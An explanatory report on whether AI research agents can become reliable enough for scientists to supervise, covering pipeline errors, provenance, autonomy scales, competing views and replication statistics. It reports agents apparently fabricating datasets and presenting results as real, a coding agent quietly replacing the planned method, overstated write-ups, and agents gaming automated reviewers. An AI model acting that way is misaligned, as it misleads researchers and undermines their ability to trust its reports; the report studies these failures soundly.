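# Whether automated scientific discovery can become reliable enough for human researchers to supervise it

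## What an automated research system does and what supervising it means

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer systems to do scientists' work, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data and writing up results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. In the 2000s, Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and revised them based on the results. Large language models, which generate text and computer code, have since greatly widened the range of such systems. A program built on one of these models can search the literature, write and run an analysis, and draft a paper.

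*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI research agent as a system that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of research. A chatbot that a scientist prompts at every turn does not meet this definition.

The question is whether research agents' results can become dependable enough for scientists to stop redoing or rechecking all the work. Scientists would then supervise the agents by setting the questions, standards and limits, auditing a share of the work, and taking responsibility for all of it. The question concerns ordinary research errors, not systems that deliberately evade their overseers.

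### One project from question to review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built an agent named The AI Scientist that carries out every stage of a machine-learning project, and errors can enter at each one. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one paper above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

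People began by giving the agent a broad topic, the workshop's theme of the limitations of deep learning. The agent then generated research directions, each with a rationale and an experimental plan. The risk at this stage is that an idea reads well but has little substance. Ding and colleagues describe two studies of this by Si and colleagues. In one, expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the other, people carried out ideas, and those rated highly novel did not hold up.

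The agent then searched the literature through Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, and discarded ideas that were too similar to published work. This step did not check whether the published work was right. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an agent for ways to improve self-control. The search returns many papers supporting "ego depletion", the claim that willpower runs down with use, all published before attempts to replicate the effect. The agent builds a proposal on them, and an automated evaluator rewards the proposal for novelty and citation support. False references spread in a similar way. *GhostCite* (2026) documents invalid citations that recur in as many as 16 papers.

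The system then forms a hypothesis and plans how to test it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, ran four machine-learning projects through a pipeline of six agents, and three of the four failed. For one project, the agents planned to train a model on a fixed set of recorded data, but the method they chose learns only by acting in its environment, so all the work that followed from the plan was wasted.

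For the experiments, The AI Scientist wrote a working script, tried variations of it in parallel and carried the most promising one into the next round. It could try up to 57 variations over four rounds, with at most an hour for each. A variation passed if the code ran and a vision model detected no problems in the plots. Code can pass both checks and still run a different experiment from the one planned. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the coding agent was supposed to combine two published methods, but it hit its time limit with one per cent of the training done and rewrote the program to use a simpler standard technique.

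At the analysis stage, their evaluating agent tended to read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, so it repeated the favourable results they reported. In one case, testing went ahead even though the baseline, the method the new one was compared against, performed 95% below its established benchmark. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a worse problem. His team gave two agents, including a later version of The AI Scientist, a dataset with deliberate noise in it. The AI Scientist sometimes reported 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. Both agents had apparently at times invented a dataset, analysed it and described the results as coming from the original.

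The write-up adds its own distortion, usually exaggeration. Trehan and Chopra's drafts claimed to be "the first ever paper" in an area, whatever the experiments had found. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of Sakana's system, includes a review that criticizes one of the system's workshop papers for its citations, imprecise description and "too confident interpretation".

The last stage is machine review. Sakana's automated reviewer generates five reviews of a paper and merges them into a verdict. Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR submissions with known decisions. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, where two committees judged the same papers separately. But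 the automated reviewer accepted 52% of rejected papers, while the human committees accepted 17%. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of papers differ and a conference's decision doesn't always reflect a paper's quality. Still, a final stage that accepts about half of the papers that people reject gives little protection against earlier mistakes.

Those mistakes accumulate because each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) names error propagation as the main limitation of this design. The first version of *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) had 12 stages, and poor intermediate results compounded from one stage to the next. A later version has 23 smaller stages, each with formal conditions, such as requiring the agent to mark at least two hypotheses as falsifiable. Such conditions detect missing items, but a foolish hypothesis still passes if it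 has the right label.

People also did a good deal in Sakana's project. The team filtered the agent's outputs at each stage and chose the three submissions partly by checking that the code did what the paper claimed, though it changed nothing in the papers themselves. Yamada and colleagues rightly point out that the agent would have produced the same papers without the filtering, among others and at greater cost. But someone would still have had to find them, which is exactly the work a supervisor hopes to avoid. These trials used models from 2024 and 2025, so the errors may well be rarer now, but they enter at the same places.

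### Finished, correct and checkable

An agent can complete its task by handing over a manuscript even if the claims are false or nobody else can check them. Shah's agents finished their reports, but the reports were false. An agent might also reach a true conclusion and leave no record that lets a reader confirm it. A wrong result with a full record does less harm than these two cases may suggest, because an auditor can find the error.

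Ding and colleagues surveyed what 24 research systems make available to such an auditor. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or execution traces (logs of what the agent did at each step) for only 38%. The survey did not test whether the code still runs, so the share of results that an outsider could regenerate may be lower. King proposes a machine-readable record for every claim, containing the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, the analyses, and which contributions were human. This provenance record should also list failed attempts, since one success in fifty tries means something different from one success in one try.

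A record makes it possible to reproduce a result, which means getting it again from the same data and code. For example, a colleague might rerun a training script with the same seed and get the same accuracy. This shows only that the reported number came from the reported program. If the program generates fake data, rerunning it will produce the same fake data.

Replication is more demanding because it requires a consistent result from new data or a new experiment, as when psychologists repeat a self-control study with new participants. Researchers in the field use the term loosely. The AI Scientist has "replication nodes" that rerun one experiment with different random seeds, which tests whether the result was luck but doesn't change the data or the method. King asks that laboratories reproduce results independently of one another and on different implementations, which is replication in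 the sense used here.

A check is any procedure that passes or rejects a result. It is independent if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the system that produced the result. When a program predicts that a new alloy will be hard and an instrument then measures the alloy, the instrument may be wrong, but not for the same reason as the program. Sakana's five reviews lack this independence because they come from one model with one prompt, so a misreading in the first is likely to recur in the rest. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends the point to whole pipelines, describing replication by agents that share an architecture as "an echo". That argument is based on how the systems are built, and researchers have to measure how much the errors of different models actually overlap.

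### The supervisor's part

A researcher who uses AI as a tool still does the research. She gives it small tasks, such as finding papers or fixing a function, and judges each answer. A researcher who approves every step lets an agent do the work, but the agent must wait for him to review the plan, then the code, then the results. A supervisor sets the conditions in advance, lets the agent work until it has a result, and then inspects part of what it did.

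*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of software development, draws the same contrast between a person "in the loop" and one "on the loop". A person on the loop authorises a range of reversible actions beforehand, can halt the machine at any time and audits a sample later. According to the study, most disputes about human oversight are about which of the two arrangements people have in mind.

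The supervisor still chooses the research question. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should keep this choice because what is worth knowing depends on changing social needs. The supervisor also sets the standard of evidence before the work starts, including how strong the baseline must be, how many repeat runs to require and when a replication is necessary. She sets limits on money, data, equipment and permitted actions. She chooses what to audit and inspects the logs and code herself, much as Shah proposes that journals and conferences should do. She is responsible for all the results, including those she did not inspect.

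A supervisor gives up first-hand knowledge of how each result came about, and with it the chance to stop an error before the next stage builds on it. She also gives up the many small decisions that researchers make as they go, which Trehan and Chopra found they had to specify in advance. Her confidence has to rest on the known reliability of the agent and of the checks. A researcher who has time to approve every step can work with an unreliable agent, but a supervisor can do so only if something other than her own reading catches the errors.

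The share of the work an agent does is a poor guide to whether it is ready to be supervised through occasional audits. Trehan and Chopra rated experimental design, execution and writing in their one successful project as at least 95% AI. But the pipeline did not flag that the experiment's output had degenerated, so a person had to step in, and people also toned down the claims in the draft. A supervisor who audited one project in ten would most likely have missed the degenerated output.

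### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have published scales that rank research systems by how much they do without people. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supports local operations as an ordinary digital tool | Lead, carry out and verify everything |
| L1 | Helps with bounded tasks such as search, summary and drafting | Organise the work and make every consequential judgment |
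| L2 | Writes code, runs analyses and produces results, sometimes over many steps | Verify the outputs and decide what to accept |
| L3 | Coordinates most of the project, including validation and revision | Supervise at a higher level, handle exceptions and intervene |
| L4 | Completes research from end to end | Govern the institution and audit afterwards |

The researcher who uses a tool is at L1, the one who approves every step is at L2, and the supervisor is at L3. The survey reserves L3 for systems whose output is scientifically credible without routine verification, and in May 2026 it counted no existing system as a mature case. A researcher can still treat an L2 system as if it were L3, but she would then be accepting results that nobody had verified.

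Scales differ in what they measure. *AutoResearch AI* places The AI Scientist at L2, because people still judge whether its findings are valid. Ding and colleagues place it at L4 on a scale from L0 to L5, because its results feed into its next step. Their labels are hard to apply consistently. A second coder, working from abstracts, agreed on the autonomy level for only five of ten sampled systems. The supervisor's role best fits level 4 of King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At that level, people specify "high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points". King insists that autonomy and reliability be reported separately, since a system at the top of his scale could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

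The high levels on these scales often turn on the closed loop, a process in which the system uses the outcome of one experiment to choose the next without a person deciding. Adam is the standard example. It held rival hypotheses about which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, picked an experiment that would tell them apart, ran it by robot, revised the probability of each hypothesis and picked again. How much a closed loop is worth depends on what comes back through it. Ding and colleagues found nine systems with closed loops, and in seven of them the returning signal was an internal score of some kind, such as a benchmark result or an automated review. Only in CAMEO, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents, did a physical measurement steer the next experiment. (For the ninth, the developers claimed a closed loop without evidence of how it worked.)

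Even when an automated system runs physical experiments, its errors can go unnoticed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of records that store the command instead of what happened. If a robot is told to dispense 50 microlitres but delivers 40, the program then updates its model as if the robot had delivered 50.

People may also need to play more than one role in a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model with the help of agents, rates the agents' autonomy on each task using a five-level scale. The agents reached level 4 in running experiments, which means they worked alone within human objectives. In designing model architectures, they stayed at level 2 and never passed level 3. People could supervise the experiments while still working through the design themselves.

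Differences of this kind are larger between fields. *AutoResearch AI* finds high autonomy most credible where a computer can run and quickly verify the product, as in mathematics and computing, and least credible where a claim depends on physical experiments, slow confirmation or ethical constraints. The harm a mistake can do also matters. King notes that a false sentence is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a laboratory can destroy equipment or hurt someone. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) accepts full autonomy as an ideal for a chemistry laboratory that owns its instruments, but rejects it for national facilities shared by many teams, where the consequences of a failure are too serious. Musslick and colleagues add that an accurate prediction may be enough in applied work, while in basic science a correct result is incomplete if no person understands it. The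 same error rate could therefore be acceptable in a first screen of candidate materials, where a cheap later test discards the failures, but far too high in choosing a dose for a clinical trial.

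## Three answers and where they part

Researchers disagree about how much of science people could supervise in this way. Some expect supervision to work across most research. Others think it depends on whether a field has an independent way to test results. A third group wants researchers to keep doing the work themselves. The grouping is this report's own, and few of the people in it have written about supervision directly. Most were discussing autonomy, automation or the purpose of science, so several fit their group only in part.

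### Supervision is within reach across most research

Companies that build the models base this case on what they see in their own laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision", with a target date of March 2028. In September 2026 it reported that it already had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to scale a system up.

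OpenAI also reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, on both easy and hard tasks. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Someone who has to step in that often is closer to approving steps than to auditing a sample. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are the ones a supervisor would most want to know about.

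In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes two futures of this kind. In the one it thinks more likely, AI systems do most of the work of AI development while "humans continue to set research directions and judge results". In the other, the systems build their own successors, and people put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab". Anthropic extends the argument from AI research to the rest of science because it expects the skills involved to transfer. This is a forecast, since the essay's measurements come from software and AI development.

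The essay's best example is a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment, which is close to the division of labour a supervisor wants. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents had met a standard that did not cover everything that mattered.

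Rising capability is only part of the case, because even a very good agent will make mistakes. The next step is that unreliable parts can form a reliable whole if people add enough checks. If one check misses a tenth of the errors, and a second misses a tenth of those that remain, only one error in a hundred gets through. This works only if the second check does not tend to miss the same errors as the first. None of the people discussed here states this as a general argument, but Anthropic's account of its own code review comes closest. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Skilled engineers had written that code and missed those bugs, though by the same estimate the automated reviews would still have missed about two thirds of them.

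Human research goes wrong too, so perfection is the wrong standard for a machine. Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, makes this point about laboratory work. In the AIhub interview *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), he says that people "aren't as accurate and don't record things as well as automation does". In an essay for the University of Cambridge, he adds that a computer that plans and runs its own experiments can log all of them, which makes the work easier to reproduce. He is also not very worried about language models stating falsehoods. "Hallucinations are hypotheses", he says, because physical experiments decide what is true in science, and a false hypothesis should fail its test.

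King compares the future of science to chess, where computers went from playing badly to beating the world champion within his lifetime. He sees a continuum of scientific ability from current machines through the average scientist to Newton and Einstein. If it has no sharp cutoff, machines should advance along it as computers, algorithms and data improve. He told AIhub that machines still lack "the big picture" and are not close to directing research by themselves. A supervisor could use a machine that is strong at everything except choosing a direction, though King was not discussing supervision.

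Sakana AI, whose agent wrote the workshop papers described earlier, expects a similar change in the scientist's job, with scientists set to "move up the food chain", as Undark reports. Hector Zenil, who led a review of automated science, goes well beyond supervision and expects systems that do science "without a scientist in the loop", according to King's College London.

The Transmitter's neuroscience essay *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* predicts that agents will produce good and bad research in vast quantities, much as factories produce good and bad cloth, and that the public will gain if someone can pick out the reliable results. Thousands of agents working on one open dataset could engage in "industrial-scale p-hacking", trying analyses until one happens to look significant. To prevent this, the essay proposes a method from machine-learning competitions.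 Researchers and their agents would explore a public dataset to form hypotheses, then test them on data that had been kept private. Agents might become more rigorous than human peer reviewers, because they have time to check the data and code behind every claim.

### Supervision needs an independent check

King's remark about hallucinations assumes that a good test follows each claim. His team verified Adam's discoveries about yeast by hand in the laboratory. A second group of researchers holds that how far anyone can trust an automated result depends on the quality of that test.

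In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues argue that trust in a discovery "tracks how strong an independent check its domain allows". They rank checks from proof assistants at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They find that most research agents work in areas whose checks rank near the bottom.

Their survey also gives a reason to doubt that adding more checks is enough. Like Sakana's five automated reviews, agents that debate a result until they agree are not independent of one another, so they can grow more confident without becoming more correct. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which language models judging other models' answers gave consistent verdicts on repeated runs, but the order of the answers strongly biased them. Training a paper-writing agent against an automated reviewer can make things worse, because the agent learns to produce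 whatever the reviewer rewards, such as confident phrasing, and its scores rise while its accuracy stays the same.

A different kind of check worked better in FunSearch, where a language model proposed programs and a separate evaluator ran and scored them. The surviving programs led to mathematical advances. By contrast, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on the same model.

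Ding and colleagues hold people to the same standard. In their view, a scientist's final approval doesn't by itself make a project safe to trust. Her approval is one more check, and it is only as reliable as her ability to tell good work from bad. If the record shows only that she accepted an agent's draft, readers can't tell whether she reviewed it carefully.

Biomedicine shows how much the expense of testing can matter. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts it with mathematics and program search, where a computer can cheaply test a candidate solution, often as soon as it appears. Agents in those fields can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that pass, an approach that has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer,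 so agents have to learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback". Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but the paper describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

They still see a role for agents in such fields. They propose that AI continually check hypotheses against new results and record the hypothesis behind each result. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, and so keep control of the tests, which are the scarcest resource.

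Neither paper says outright that supervision is impossible without an independent check. Ding and colleagues make a claim about degree, and they studied AI and machine-learning research. The stricter conclusion, that supervision requires such a check, follows only for a supervisor, because she does not check most results herself.

An optimist can reply that almost every field has some independent check. The Transmitter's essayist concedes that experimental science has nothing like formal proof, but points to its long-standing ways to limit false conclusions, such as rigorous statistics, randomized experiments and preregistration (publishing the planned analysis before seeing the data). The reply is a strong one, and it narrows the disagreement, because both sides want results tested against something outside the model. They still differ on how conclusive the available tests are and how many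 of them anyone has the resources to run.

### Researchers must stay inside the work

A third group doubts that any set of checks can replace a researcher who knows the work first-hand. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that agents are already useful "co-scientists", and they exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof within seconds. Their argument concerns the natural sciences, and their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through a solid-state battery.

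Software can search for a material with high conductivity, but someone has to decide whether the field is held back more by conductivity or by the difficulty of manufacturing the material at scale. Bisht and colleagues fear that AI pushes this choice towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. The narrowing is modest, and the study concerns scientists using AI, not agents working alone, but it suggests that individual researchers can gain from tools that make their field less varied.

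Recognizing a weak result is even harder to hand over. An experienced researcher notices that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, and often can't fully explain how she knew. Papers leave out this knowledge, along with most failed attempts, so a model trained on papers has little chance to learn it. When a simulation predicts a highly conductive electrolyte, a good researcher asks whether the simulation's assumptions produced the number, and whether boundaries between the grains of a real sample would slow the ions. Bisht and colleagues report that agents often fail to ask such questions. They cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs' records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases.

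They also cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. The pattern came from a quasicrystal, an ordered structure that does not repeat, and the discovery won him a Nobel Prize 29 years later. They argue that a model trained on the consensus would probably have thrown the observation away. But many of Shechtman's colleagues were also hostile to it for years, so the story shows the value of one stubborn researcher who trusted his own measurement more than it shows that people in general handle anomalies well.

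In response to the point about human error, Bisht and colleagues agree that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but argue that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals attack each other's findings and try to replicate them. They doubt that a group of AI systems would correct one another in the same way. To test how alike the systems are, they gave 12 leading models from four providers about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. On a measure of similarity in meaning, answers from different providers scored 0.64 for the materials papers, and repeated answers from a single model scored only slightly higher, at 0.72. Asking ten models instead of asking one model ten times raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6. The experiment measured variety of ideas, but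 didn't test whether the models make the same mistakes, which a supervisor would need to know when using one model to check another.

Their position is less absolute than the paper's title suggests. They call autonomous AI scientists a goal worth pursuing and propose ways to build them, including training on simulations and a public register in which agents would record every hypothesis before testing it. Their definition of a co-scientist requires only that people keep at least one of several tasks, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results, so a supervisor who sets the question would satisfy it. The argument about tacit knowledge still applies to that supervisor, because she relies on the agent to notice when a result looks wrong.

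Other critics base their objections on what science is for. David Leslie, who directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, told Undark that science is a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, and that a predictive model is "just getting a small slice" of it. He says researchers bring values and biases to that practice, and that its history and institutions affect whose questions get answered. His objection would apply even if every result an agent produced were correct.

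Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, objects to the supervisory role itself. He argues that people who talk of keeping humans "in the loop" of an autonomous system treat scientists as add-ons to their own field. He would have people do the science and AI systems check it. He also thinks that claims of lower costs often leave out the cost of paying people to oversee the process and verify the results. His last objection is that the systems are opaque, so scientists would know little about how a result arose and would struggle to explain its limits and uncertainties to the public. If people read it, a full provenance record would answer part of this objection.

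In *The AI Scientist*, a lesson in their online course on language models, Bergstrom and West object to treating papers as the product of science the way televisions are the product of a factory. They write, "The value of science derives from the human understanding that is created". Their complaints about quality concern Sakana's 2024 system, which misreported its own methods. Later systems may do better, but Bergstrom and West say they would find the whole approach misguided even if machines could write rigorous papers.

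Researchers who stop doing the work might also gradually lose the skill they need to supervise it. The critics nearly make this argument. Bergstrom and West quote a 2025 piece by Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman, who warn that scientists who hand over their work give up the chance to "grow our understanding, spark new ideas and develop as researchers". *The Industrialization of Research* asks who will train the next generation of scientists when AI does the science. Anthropic's essay, which otherwise makes the case for automation, includes an employee's remark about days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one person's remark, but supervisors most need to understand the work when it breaks down.

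### Five questions that divide them

*How often are agents' results wrong, and how fast is that share falling?* The companies' figures measure this only indirectly. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and it counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction, so a session could pass with an error the user had overlooked. If outside teams found error rates falling steeply in biology and chemistry as well as in software, supervision across most of research would look realistic. If the rates fell only in work that a computer can test, that would support the view of Ding and colleagues. The case for staying inside the work would be strongest if the remaining errors were the kind only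 a practising researcher notices.

Some evidence suggests that improvement would have to come from better models. In the evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffolding of tools and critics around it accounted for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that better scaffolding will not fix the failures. The result could equally support optimism, because the models are the part that has been improving fastest. It counts mainly against the hope of making a weak model reliable by adding more copies of it.

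*Do independent checks exist outside mathematics?* The main candidates are private test data, replications and physical measurements. If they catch most wrong results at a price laboratories can afford, the optimists and Ding and colleagues will have little left to disagree about. If they work only in some fields, people can supervise agents only in those fields. The checks themselves may also require expert judgment. Bisht and colleagues give the example of an impedance spectrum, which measures how a battery material responds to alternating current. Someone has to work out which part of the signal comes from the material and which from the electrical contacts, and experienced researchers have much of that skill without having written it down. If most measurements are like this, an experiment can serve as a check only with a researcher who still does such work.

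Even good auditors may not keep up with the volume that agents produce. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and Google DeepMind has published a policy essay on research agents with "the new validation bottleneck in science" in its title. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) addresses this with a design in which scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue, agents carry out the work, and separate audit agents help the scientists follow what happened. But if the audit agents miss the same errors as the research agents, the scientists will receive a clear account of a wrong result. The optimists' case would gain most from evidence that people who inspect a small sample catch most of the serious errors. If that works only after a proof checker or a test has removed most of the bad results, supervision will remain limited to fields that have such checks. And if auditors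 miss errors that the people doing the work would have caught, that would be a strong reason not to separate auditing from research.

*Is earlier automation a fair guide?* King draws on chess, and The Transmitter's essayist on the textile industry. A chess program either wins or loses, and a buyer can inspect a piece of cloth, but a false scientific finding can pass for a true one for years. Bisht and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that scientists had stated formally fifty years before, with an unambiguous test of success. The most relevant history is therefore that of research tasks whose results were hard to score. If scientists came to rely on machines for such tasks without rechecking each output, and error rates stayed low, the optimists have a precedent. If this happened only after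 someone had found an easy and trustworthy test, the precedent supports Ding and colleagues. If machines took over narrow steps while scientists went on interpreting every result, past automation would give little support for handing over whole projects.

The last question is whether people can delegate judgment and understanding. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. Its researchers selected 129 moments because a colleague working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and asked various models for a better one. A model that was shown how each session ended rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the human's choice 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were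 rated better only about 20% of the time.

*ASI-Bench* (2026) points to a different weakness. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 60 research tasks, giving them progressively less guidance. Removing instructions about which method to use lowered the average score only from 29.10 to 26.62. The agents had more trouble turning a method into a complete research procedure. A supervisor who names an approach and leaves the details to the agent would therefore be delegating the part that the agents did worst.

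Better performance on both kinds of test, on problems that nobody had selected to favour the machine, would strengthen the case for broad supervision. If agents learned to judge well only where they could practise against a reliable test, supervision would have to be limited to those areas. To test understanding, researchers could compare people who had only audited a finding with people who had produced it, and see whether both groups could explain it, spot its limits and build on it. A large gap between the groups would support Bergstrom and West's case, and a small one would weaken it. Part of their case would remain even then, because they and Leslie also hold that doing science is worth something to the people who do it, which no measurement of error rates can disprove.

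## How reliable is reliable enough

Several large projects have tried to replicate samples of published human research. Success rates varied but were typically about half.

### The human record

The newest and widest of these projects is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). It attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time) with the same pattern as the original. By that measure, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% of the papers if each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

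Earlier replication projects each covered one field. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) repeated laboratory experiments from 23 high-impact papers and counted a numerical result as replicated if it met at least three of five criteria. A 2015 psychology project tried to replicate 100 studies. Caltech's *Experimental Economics* gives its success rate as 36%, while *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) gives 40% and notes that the figure depends on how one counts.

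| Field | Sample | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% or 40% |
| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 studies | 61% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 112 effects | 46% |
| Social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% |
| Psychology papers within the 2026 project | 58 papers | 49% |
| Economics papers within the 2026 project | 24 papers | 42.5% |

The cancer figure may overstate the field's reliability. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, partly because the data needed to compute effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). Kane and Kimmelman suspect that laboratories with more confidence in their results were more willing to help, although the team found no link between sharing materials and successful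 replication.

Human researchers also have trouble with reproduction, the easier test. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to reproduce 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of them from the articles' final datasets but only 28% from the raw data, because the steps between the two were hard to reconstruct.

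None of these figures is an error rate, because a replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, the team may make a mistake, or the two studies may differ in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the original worked. Their replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported, but the chance is lower if the true effect is smaller.

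A successful replication doesn't prove the original finding either, since both studies may share a faulty measure. The verdict also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) tested these methods on simulated data and concluded that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded.

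An agent whose findings replicated 60% of the time would therefore compare well with many human fields, but that would be a weak reason to stop checking its work. If it produced a hundred times as many papers at the human error rate, it would produce a hundred times as many wrong ones. Tyner and colleagues add that nobody knows the best replication rate. Exploratory research can tolerate many false leads, while research that guides policy needs a much higher rate.

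### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a project has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any single mistake spoils the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A more reliable agent can handle longer projects, but its chance of success still falls as steps are added. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

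Checking for errors along the way makes a project much more likely to succeed. If a check after each step catches and corrects 90% of the errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the whole project succeeds rises to about 90%. The same check helps much less if it is used only at the end. Without checks along the way, 37 out of 100 projects would be right and 63 wrong. The final check would reject 57 of the wrong ones and pass six, so about 85% of the surviving results would be right, but there would be only 37 sound results instead of about 90. Trehan and Chopra drew a similar lesson from their failed projects and recommend a check at every stage, from the idea to the results.

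In real projects, some mistakes are harmless, and others are easy to notice because they crash a program. Mistakes also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands the question may make twenty related errors in one project and none in the next, so fewer projects fail than the calculation suggests. But a check based on the same misunderstanding will miss it at every stage, and then the 90% figure is too optimistic. Frequent checks also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 1% of sound steps, 63% of flawless 100-step projects will need a person to step in at least once.

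### What a passed check is worth

A supervisor mostly sees results that have passed some check, so she needs to know what fraction of those are correct. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 claims, of which 300 are correct, and the check passes 95% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones. She then receives 285 correct claims and 70 wrong ones. About 20% of the claims she sees are wrong, even though the check rejected 90% of the wrong claims.

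For the general case, let p be the base rate (the share of claims that are correct before any check), s the share of correct claims that pass, and f the false pass rate (the share of wrong claims that pass). Correct claims that pass make up ps of the total, and wrong claims that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of passed claims that are correct is therefore:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In this example, the false pass rate matters far more than the share of correct claims that pass. If the check passed every correct claim, the share of passing claims that are correct would rise only from 80% to 81%. Cutting the false pass rate to 1% would raise that share to 98%. A better agent helps as much as a better check. If 90% of the agent's claims were correct before checking, about 99% of those that passed the original check would be correct.

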